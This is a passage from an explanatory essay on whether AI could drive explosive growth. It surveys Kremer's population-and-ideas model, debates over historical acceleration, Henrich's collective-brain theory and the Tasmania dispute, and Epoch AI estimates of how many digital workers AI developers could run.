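The loop depended on people turning extra income into extra children. Kremer's fuller model explains why that stopped. Population can grow only so fast, so once there are enough inventors, technology grows faster than population and income per person starts to rise. Extra income means more surviving children when incomes are low, but as incomes get high, parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child, so they have fewer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020 because people were richer, not because of famine.

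New ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer increases the population. Tom Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* why this fits the steady growth of the richest economies since about 1880. In Jones's account of technology, exponential population growth produces only exponential progress. Growth accelerates when higher output increases the number of people looking for ideas.

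Digital workers could restore that link. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies, and wealth gives it no reason to want fewer. A child takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, whereas a company can start another copy of a trained AI system as soon as it has a chip to run it on. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which summarises a report by Davidson, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital (machines and software) can substitute very effectively for labour. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital.

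That result depends on how well AI systems can substitute for people, because any work that still needs people would limit the overall pace. Population history can show that such a loop once operated through human births, but not that AI systems will do enough of the work to replace people.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Economic growth may not have been accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of the ancient data and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a single transition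 from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well. If so, the past gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended steady acceleration in a reply. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the starting population could erase the apparent speed-up. But he argued that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence. The data since 1500 are much better, and they show growth accelerating over several centuries in a way that a model of separate jumps fits badly. A model with several jumps also has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

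*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) is the most developed alternative, a history of three jumps. It describes world output over two million years as a series of eras, each with its own constant doubling time.

| Era | Output doubled every | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
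| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model dates industry so late because it has industry taking over slowly, with old and new kinds of growth helping each other. Farming replaced hunting more abruptly, since both needed the same land and labour. Each era grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another era arrived with a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Estimates of when it would arrive, based on the amount of growth in earlier eras, range from 1976 to 2120.

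This is a lot to infer from two or three transitions, and recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. World output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years in 2020, which the model treats as halfway through the change to industry. It took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

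The two patterns differ less in their implications for the future than in their causes. Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, finds it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes and gives real weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But he points out that if each jump shortens doubling times a hundredfold or more, the jumps can also add up to a singularity. Kremer's loop explains why growth should speed up, and researchers can check whether AI would restore it. A list of past jumps does not provide such a mechanism, and Roodman knows of no simple set of equations that would produce them. The forecast of another jump therefore rests on the pattern alone, where the data are weakest.

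### More researchers for the same progress

Modern records show more directly how research effort turns into ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the ideas it produced in several industries. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Progress |
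|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Since the early 1970s | 18-fold | Density kept doubling about every two years |
| Maize and soybean seeds | 1969–2009 | about 23-fold | Yields rose no faster than before |
| New medicines in the US | 1970–2015 | about 9-fold | Yearly approvals roughly doubled |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | about 23-fold | Productivity grew no faster |

Across the US economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research effort has halved every 13 years, so effort has had to double that often to keep growth constant. The size of the decline depends on which research is counted, though. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pests and weeds to research on seeds, they found that effort in the main crops had grown only about two- to sevenfold.

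Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the method divides each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises output for many years but gradually loses its value. In farming, for example, some research only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt. If research effort grows steadily, however, a fixed delay between research and its benefits does not affect the measured rate of decline in research productivity, because it changes every year's figure by the same proportion.

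Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* instead argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. That could explain part of the economy-wide slowdown, but it is less convincing for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip measures the technology itself rather than how well firms use it.

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite these results, which rule out the simplest version of Kremer's loop, in which ideas never get harder to find, but not the loop altogether. In Kremer's general version, population growth is proportional to p raised to the power λ − β(1 − α), and growth accelerates if that power is above zero. If λ is 1 and land's share, 1 − α, is a third, growth accelerates only if β is less than 3. Kremer estimated β at 0.6 and λ at 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that people help one another invent more than they hinder one another.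 For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1, just enough to stop the acceleration. Garfinkel also warns that with more recent data the model may no longer predict accelerating growth.

The result is just as sensitive to the share of land, or of any other input that can't grow with the economy. If that share is a tenth, as Kremer suggests for an economy that also builds up capital, β could be as high as 10 before the acceleration stopped. For digital workers, the equivalent of land might be electricity, experiments that can't be sped up, or tasks that still need a person. The harder ideas are to find, the smaller the share of these fixed inputs has to be for the acceleration to continue.

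### When scientists move

Research effort and knowledge usually grow together, so it is hard to tell whether more researchers cause more ideas. Two political upheavals give better evidence, because in each, many scientists moved for reasons largely unrelated to the state of research where they arrived.

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish scholars from German universities, and many of them went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, compares patents by American inventors in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists who did not come. After 1933, patenting by Americans rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so the economists also used the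 fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they went, and again found a substantial increase. Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive, and most of the gain came from new inventors whom the émigrés attracted.

The second upheaval was the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from their Western colleagues and become especially strong in certain fields. After 1992 about a thousand of them emigrated, and several hundred settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet strengths with those whose work did not. Those whose work overlapped began to publish less. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely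 to write a paper that became a major success. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

One plausible reason for the difference is that chemistry had room to expand. Chemical companies could hire more people when a field became promising, whereas mathematics had a fairly fixed number of university posts and pages in leading journals. Extra mathematicians mostly took the places of others, so λ in the idea production function was close to zero for American mathematics in the 1990s, at least as measured by publications.

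Patenting in the country as a whole probably rose by less than 31%, because new inventors who entered the émigrés' fields may have left other fields. Papers are also a poor measure of ideas when journal space is limited, and American mathematicians may have learned Soviet methods that helped their later work. Neither episode added scientists to the world, but most of the dismissed chemists could no longer have done research in Germany, whereas many of the Soviet mathematicians could have continued at home on poor pay.

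Copies of an AI system need no professorships, so they would escape the limit that seems to have mattered most in the Soviet case. But they need computing power, which is also scarce, and if people have to read and judge their results before anyone can use them, human attention could limit output as the fixed number of posts did.

### Why not China?

China's history seems hard to reconcile with the idea that larger populations invent more. By the figures Kremer uses, China had 110 million people in 1500, when Europe had 81 million, and 225 million in 1750, when Europe had 140 million. It also had printing, gunpowder and the compass centuries before Europe did. Yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had only a few million people.

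In the model, a place's technology depends on how many people's ideas reach it, so the most populous country need not industrialise first. Ideas cross borders, even if they take centuries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses technology from all over the world. Britain in 1750 could likewise draw on Chinese inventions as well as its own. Because ideas spread, the second test used regions that had no contact with one another. The spread of ideas does not explain, however, why the new machines appeared at one end of Eurasia and not the other.

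Kremer suggests that crowding may have made people in China and India poorer, and that poorer people invent less. Poverty may have reduced China's advantage in numbers, but it is unlikely to have reversed it. Kremer calculates that if land's share of output is a third, a larger population lowers total invention only if each person's inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income, so that halving someone's income would cut their inventiveness to less than an eighth. When the model includes capital, inventiveness may have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

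Institutions offer a better explanation. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated an economy with a loop like Kremer's and found that the loop alone could not reproduce the sudden rise in living standards. Arguably the most important additional factor was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors, through property rights and similar institutions. Kremer also allows that differences in institutions can outweigh differences in population in comparisons between countries or over short periods, and that these institutional differences average out only over very long periods.

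The economist Justin Yifu Lin argues in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995) that China's large population became much less of an advantage when the way people invented things changed. For most of history, farmers and craftsmen made useful discoveries by accident or through trial and error, so a country with more of them made more discoveries. From the seventeenth century, Europeans relied increasingly on mathematics and planned experiments, which depended on a much smaller number of trained people. China's civil service examinations rewarded mastery of the Confucian classics, so its most ambitious students had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods.

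## How inventors depend on shared knowledge

A large population helps invention only if its members can learn from one another; otherwise, each would have to rediscover fire. Chiang's fourth claim, that inventors must build on each other's work, is close to what anthropologists call the collective brain. On this view, a society's inventiveness depends more on how many people share and recombine knowledge than on individual cleverness. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) reviews a well-known statement of this view, Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich holds that people can live in so many habitats because of tools and customs that built up over generations, not because each person is clever enough to work out how to survive there.

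One of the book's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they made into flour. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but they seem to have skipped preparation steps that disable an enzyme which destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker despite eating plenty, and both died. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either, but they had learned the recipe from their elders.

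### How copying loses skills and builds them

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the idea into a model. Take a craft such as making fishing nets.

1. Every learner tries to copy the best net-maker in the population.
2. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, because they miss details that are hard to see or remember.
3. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.
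4. The best of the new generation becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

Whether nets get better or worse depends on how bad the typical copy is and how good the luckiest one is:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners in contact with one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how widely the copies vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability distribution Henrich chose for the errors. Copying losses lower skill, while variation raises it because a larger population is more likely to include someone who makes an exceptionally good net.

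If α is eight times β, about one learner in 3,000 outdoes the master. The chance that at least one learner does so is 74% in a group of 4,000 and 24% in a group of 800. The table applies the equation to skills of different difficulty and gives changes in units of β.

| How hard the skill is to copy (α ÷ β) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
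|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

If a population shrank from 4,000 learners to 800, it would keep improving at the two easier skills, but the third would decay until people fell back on a simpler version of the craft that 800 learners could sustain.

Extra learners bring sharply diminishing returns in this model. Going from one million learners to two million adds only as much per generation as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns diminish further if copying errors follow a bell curve, which makes extreme luck rarer. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Krist Vaesen, found that Henrich's main result still holds with that change, but that losing people does somewhat less damage. Better copying helps more than extra learners do. Each time α falls by an amount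 equal to β, the number of learners needed to keep a skill falls by almost two thirds, so writing and schools could have the same effect as a much larger population.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, one of the isolated regions in Kremer's comparison. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits a model in which only the harder skills decay. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excluded children, older people and one sex, and arrived at about 800 learners for any one craft.

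Other archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. Grease on the skin, for example, might have kept out the cold better than clothing. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which has a similar climate and lies further from the equator. People there wore sewn capes and leggings, fished with nets, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

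Vaesen, Collard and colleagues think the Tasmanian record contradicts the model. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), they argue that the only artefact the Tasmanians clearly stopped making is the bone point, which takes little skill to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After giving it up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed on the island, as Henrich allows. He describes the apparent end of fishing as perhaps the most striking loss, but even that is uncertain, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

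In their 2016 reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They may be right, but the objection about bone points is a good one. Tasmania is evidence that an isolated people can give up a useful tool, but much weaker evidence that they had become too few to remember how to make it.

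Vaesen and colleagues also attack the assumption that everyone copies the best, but here the model's defenders have the stronger case. Studies of small societies mostly find that children learn from their parents, and if people learned only from their parents, a larger population would be no better at keeping its skills. But in many of the same studies, people start with what their parents taught them and later turn to others who are clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, report learning most things from a parent, yet young men learn to hunt elephants from the great elephant hunters. The model requires only some learning of this kind. If half the learners copy the best and half copy only their parents, the population needs at most about twice as many people to keep a skill.

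### Counting tools

The Pacific islands provide a cleaner test than Tasmania because there are many of them and the sea limited how much their people could learn from outsiders. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools each society had and the working parts in each tool. In two of their examples, cited by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

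Pacific island societies with more people generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. That difference works out to about a quarter more kinds for each doubling of population. The relationship is loose, though. For example, Tikopia had 22 kinds of tools with only 1,500 people, more than the 19 found in the Trobriand Islands, where 8,000 people lived.

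Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) studied 40 small societies that farm or keep animals. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools they had and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. But this was one of only two studies that supported the population explanation among the eight Vaesen and colleagues found that had tested it alongside at least one rival. Four of the others found that only environmental risk mattered. People whose food supply might fail have good reason to make specialised tools, however few people there are. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) also reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density does.

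Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures for groups on continents. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, and a band of 300 hunters may learn from thousands of people in neighbouring bands. The objection is fair and explains why islands are a better place to test the theory. But it also weakens some of the favourable evidence, such as the study of 40 food-producing societies, which used census figures too.

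Vaesen and colleagues also suggest that larger societies may have better tools because they have specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than a farmer who mends a plough twice a year, so smithing can become more elaborate even though fewer people learn it. Neither of the two favourable studies controlled for specialisation. This objection weakens Henrich's explanation of why numbers matter, but not Chiang's more limited claim that innovation needs many people, because a village of 50 can't keep a full-time blacksmith busy.

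The importance of population size may also depend on the kind of technology. In the model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defines a technology as complex when its parts depend on one another, so that changing one can spoil the rest. Population size mattered much less in its simulations. Henrich and colleagues reply that the copying errors in many of these simulations were so large that learners might as well have started at random, which would remove any benefit of a larger population.

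### Experiments with groups

*Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a 2013 laboratory experiment in which Maxime Derex and three colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make either an arrowhead, which was simple, or a fishing net, which was harder. Over 15 rounds, they drew one or the other, received a score for how much food it would catch, and saw their teammates' designs and scores. Groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, and their final tools were as good as those in the video or better.

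Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered with an estimate that a player on their own would have a 20% chance of still making nets in the last round. The figures in the reply allow a comparison between what happened and what chance alone would produce:

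| Players in group | Groups | Groups in which someone still made nets | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 11 | 11.7 |

Larger groups kept the harder skill more often, but their members were not clearly better at it. A group of 16 was more likely to include someone who kept making nets. This is the mechanism in Henrich's model, and it requires no special talent for teamwork. Henrich told Science News that "it's better to be social than smart", but the experiment varied only group size and did not compare its effect with that of intelligence.

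Having more people to learn from can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people had a single predecessor to learn from, and even then the improvement was about the same as for people working alone. Studying several planes may have overloaded people's memory and made it harder to choose what to copy.

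Contact can also make a group too uniform. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, working in groups of six, to find a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing six ingredients. The best treatments required two separate intermediate discoveries, as Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains. In some groups everyone could always see everyone else's results, and in others people saw only the results of their own subset. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% of those in partly connected groups reached the most complex cures, and nobody in a fully connected group did.

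When a cure requires two different discoveries and everyone can see the first partial success, everyone copies it and nobody makes the other discovery. People who are partly separated can make different discoveries and combine them later, but complete separation would prevent them from combining anything. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that intermediate levels of separation worked best. The task favoured this result because it had two paths that people needed to join. On a problem with only one good path, copying the leader at once would waste less effort.

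### Closed journals and open libraries

Tasks involving fishing nets and imaginary viruses differ greatly from modern research, where people share most knowledge in writing. Economists have studied several cases where access to that writing changed.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for several years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, those who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared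 in patents. The decline was about twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

The war disrupted everyone's work, but comparing fields isolates the effect of losing foreign knowledge. It doesn't isolate the effect of losing journals alone, since scientists also lost conferences, visits and letters. Still, the comparison suggests that a small number of excellent papers matter far more than the rest.

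After 1975, the US patent office expanded its network of libraries where anyone could read patents. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger found that patenting near a new library rose by 8 to 20% relative to similar regions. Local inventors also drew more on ideas from elsewhere, which suggests that reading the patents caused the increase. It did not require more inventors nearby, so the study comes closer than the island counts to separating the effect of shared knowledge from that of population. However, patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and some of the extra ones may have covered minor ideas.

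In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work, to estimate how many people in each city took an interest in science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industry took off, but the literacy rate among ordinary people did not predict growth. This fits Lin's explanation of why China fell behind, in which a small number of trained people came to matter more than the size of the population. However, the study can't show how much growth the *Encyclopédie* itself caused, because the books may have taught people useful things, or people who were already inventive may have bought them.

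### Whether AI needs a society

Some sceptics think this history rules out an intelligence explosion. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in a civilisation's tools, writing and institutions. On this view, a single brilliant machine would be like Burke and Wills, who were capable but lacked the shared knowledge they needed.

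The idea of a collective brain also suggests a different reading of Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Perhaps humans pulled so far ahead because they were the first animals whose knowledge could build up over generations. That change could happen only once, so an AI system that was somewhat better than people at accumulating knowledge would not repeat it. The system would be an unusually productive member of an economy that already accumulates knowledge.

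The opposing argument is that people rely on social learning because of limits that don't apply to machines. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous. People die, and their children have to start learning from the beginning. Nobody lives long enough to master more than a small part of what is known, so people specialise and depend on one another. AI developers can make a model larger, and the cost of running it rises roughly in proportion to its size. A trained model doesn't age, and it can hold knowledge from thousands of specialities at once, so one system might be able to do what has so far taken a civilisation.

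Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, without studying human games. In 2017, after three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered moves that human players had worked out over centuries and found others that they had missed. But a computer can play Go quickly and at almost no expense, and the rules determine who has won. A chemist or an engineer usually has to wait for an experiment, and learning from other people's experiments takes much less time and money than repeating them all.

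Developers can copy a trained model exactly, so α in Henrich's equation is zero, and a single stored file can preserve skills that a human population would lose without enough learners. But exact copying also makes β zero, and the equation then predicts no improvement, however many copies there are. New ideas have to come from deliberate search, and the virus experiment suggests that workers who share every success immediately may search too narrowly. To avoid this, a developer could keep some of its AI systems apart for a while, and experiments with groups of AI agents have begun to test how well such arrangements work.

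Access to existing knowledge is a large advantage, but much of the gain comes only once. A new patent library helped inventors catch up with ideas from elsewhere, and a language model trained on most public writing has already caught up on much of what it can learn this way. After that, progress depends on new discoveries and on unpublished knowledge, such as the know-how inside a chip factory. If AI systems can run experiments, publish their results to one another and build on them, they could form a collective brain that makes new discoveries, as human societies do now. In that case, Chiang's argument rests on his fifth claim, that replacing human inventors would take billions of digital people.

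## How many digital workers could be run

Chiang's fifth claim is that replacing human inventors would take billions of digital people. This requirement is less daunting than it sounds, because a developer trains a model only once and every copy starts with everything the model learned, whereas each human has to be raised and taught.

Each generation of humans has to be educated from scratch, and as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function) called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. People can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, and specialists need larger teams. Jones found all of these trends in the records of American inventors. In a 2010 study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he found that people began producing major ideas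 about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, and didn't make up for the delay later in life. Eight years is nearly a quarter of a career that would otherwise run from 30 to 65.

Longer study costs much less per worker for an AI developer than for human workers. If extra training costs $1 billion and the developer runs a million copies, that is $1,000 each. A model still has to look up discoveries made after its training ends, until the developer trains it again. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. That is far less than the two decades a person spends in education, and afterwards every copy has the new knowledge.

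Copies also work without rest. One copy running continuously works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A copy can also think faster than a person, although the same chips can then run fewer copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

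In his 2021 essay, Chiang doubts that speed would achieve much on its own. He imagines a program as capable as an average programmer, running at 100 times human speed for a year, which is like locking a person in a room with one task for a century. Writing a thousand lines of code a day for that century, the person could almost finish Windows XP, which supposedly had 45 million lines. But a better AI system would require a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make, even with unlimited time. This is a good objection to speeding up one average mind, but it doesn't address a developer running a great many excellent ones.

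### Copied brains and the duplicator

Hanson analysed the economics of copying workers in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. He supposed that engineers could scan a human brain and run a working simulation of it, which its owner could then copy, skills included. Employers would keep adding copies as long as each new one earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall to about the cost of the hardware. Because competition would favour the most productive minds, Hanson expected most workers to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. He thought such an economy might double in size every month or so, without any worker needing to be cleverer than the person it was copied from.

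Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, simplified the argument in his 2021 essay *The Duplicator*. He imagined a machine, taken from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies a person, including their memories. If anyone could use it, Kremer's loop could run again without waiting for people to be born and grow up.

Both arguments assume complete copies of human minds. Current AI systems are better than people at some tasks and fail at others, so counting them as "workers" makes sense only for the tasks they can do.

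### From chips to workers

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the number from OpenAI's chips. It measures work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

1. **Chips.** OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 44% of it ran models for users, and the rest trained models or tested ideas. That leaves the equivalent of about 480,000 chips for running models.
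2. **Computation.** At their theoretical top speed, these chips would perform nearly 10²⁶ operations a day. Running a model achieves only 5 to 30% of that speed, so Epoch AI uses about 10²⁵.
3. **Tokens.** GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter. That gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens from other software that uses the model, come to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median is 19 trillion a day, or about 220 million a second.
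4. **A human workday.** People think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives about 80 million workers.
5. **A correction for results.** GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to get the same work done. On software tasks that take people an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so a human workday corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million. That gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

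Epoch AI combines the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. The table shows how much the estimate changes when one assumption varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Range | Largest answer divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 |
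| Share of theoretical speed achieved | 5 to 30% | 6 |
| Parameters used per token | 50 to 300 billion | 6 |
| Tokens in a human workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

Data on messages help narrow the middle two, but there is no similar check on the number of tokens in a workday, which matters most. An older method divides the available computation by the estimated computation of a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply about 60 times. The brain figure is very uncertain, and a language model does not have to work like a brain, so the token method is the better guide for tasks that models can already complete.

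Chan and colleagues use the same method to estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. They divide 10 trillion tokens a day, the figure for OpenAI alone, by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's workday to get 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they get a range of 2 million to 200 million, and conclude that one developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Their estimate does little to confirm Epoch AI's, because they borrow its method and start from a similar number of tokens.

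The figure of 500,000 tokens is the weakest part of the estimate. It is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When RE-Bench came out in 2024, human experts with eight hours still narrowly outscored the best AI systems, so the average doesn't show how many tokens a model would need to match an expert. At 8 million tokens a day per researcher, the top of Epoch AI's range, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 1.25 million.

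Chan and colleagues also assume that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it cost ten times as much, the estimate would fall from 1.25 million to 125,000. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 employees in total, many of whom aren't researchers. So even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, one company could run many more AI researchers than it has employees, provided that AI systems become good enough to do the work.

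The company now uses these chips to serve paying customers, so it would also have to free them for research. Using only a tenth of them would cut Epoch AI's median estimate to 700,000 workers. The digital researchers would also need more chips to run experiments, and the supply of those chips may limit their research more than the number of researchers does.

OpenAI's stock of chips has grown quickly since the estimate. Epoch AI puts it at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025 and, based on forecasts of the company's electricity capacity, expected roughly another fourfold increase during 2026. If OpenAI still uses 44% of its chips to run models and each worker needs as much computation as before, the median of 7 million becomes about 43 million.

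In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) make a similar estimate for the whole world. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers could build, because this memory is in short supply and limits chip production. They then multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once, counting one continuous session of a model that carries out tasks as an agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the best current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

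With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. These figures are not adjusted for the speed or quality of the work, and they assume that all of the chips run agents. Li and Bye also doubt whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. In Hanson's economy, too, employers would stop adding copies when one more no longer earned enough to cover its cost, however many chips were available.

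### Cheaper copies as population growth

A software improvement that halves the computation each digital worker needs lets the same hardware run twice as many. Unlike new human workers, the extra digital workers are fully trained on the day the software changes.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast the number of digital workers could grow. It assumes that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 25 times a year, compared with less than 5% a year for human research effort. This counts some progress twice, because cheaper chips both lower the cost of running a model and let developers buy more computing power.

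Raw computing power may understate what newer chips can do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

More recent price data support a steep fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this rate with a car's price dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. They find that AI has become cheaper about four times as fast as DNA sequencing did.

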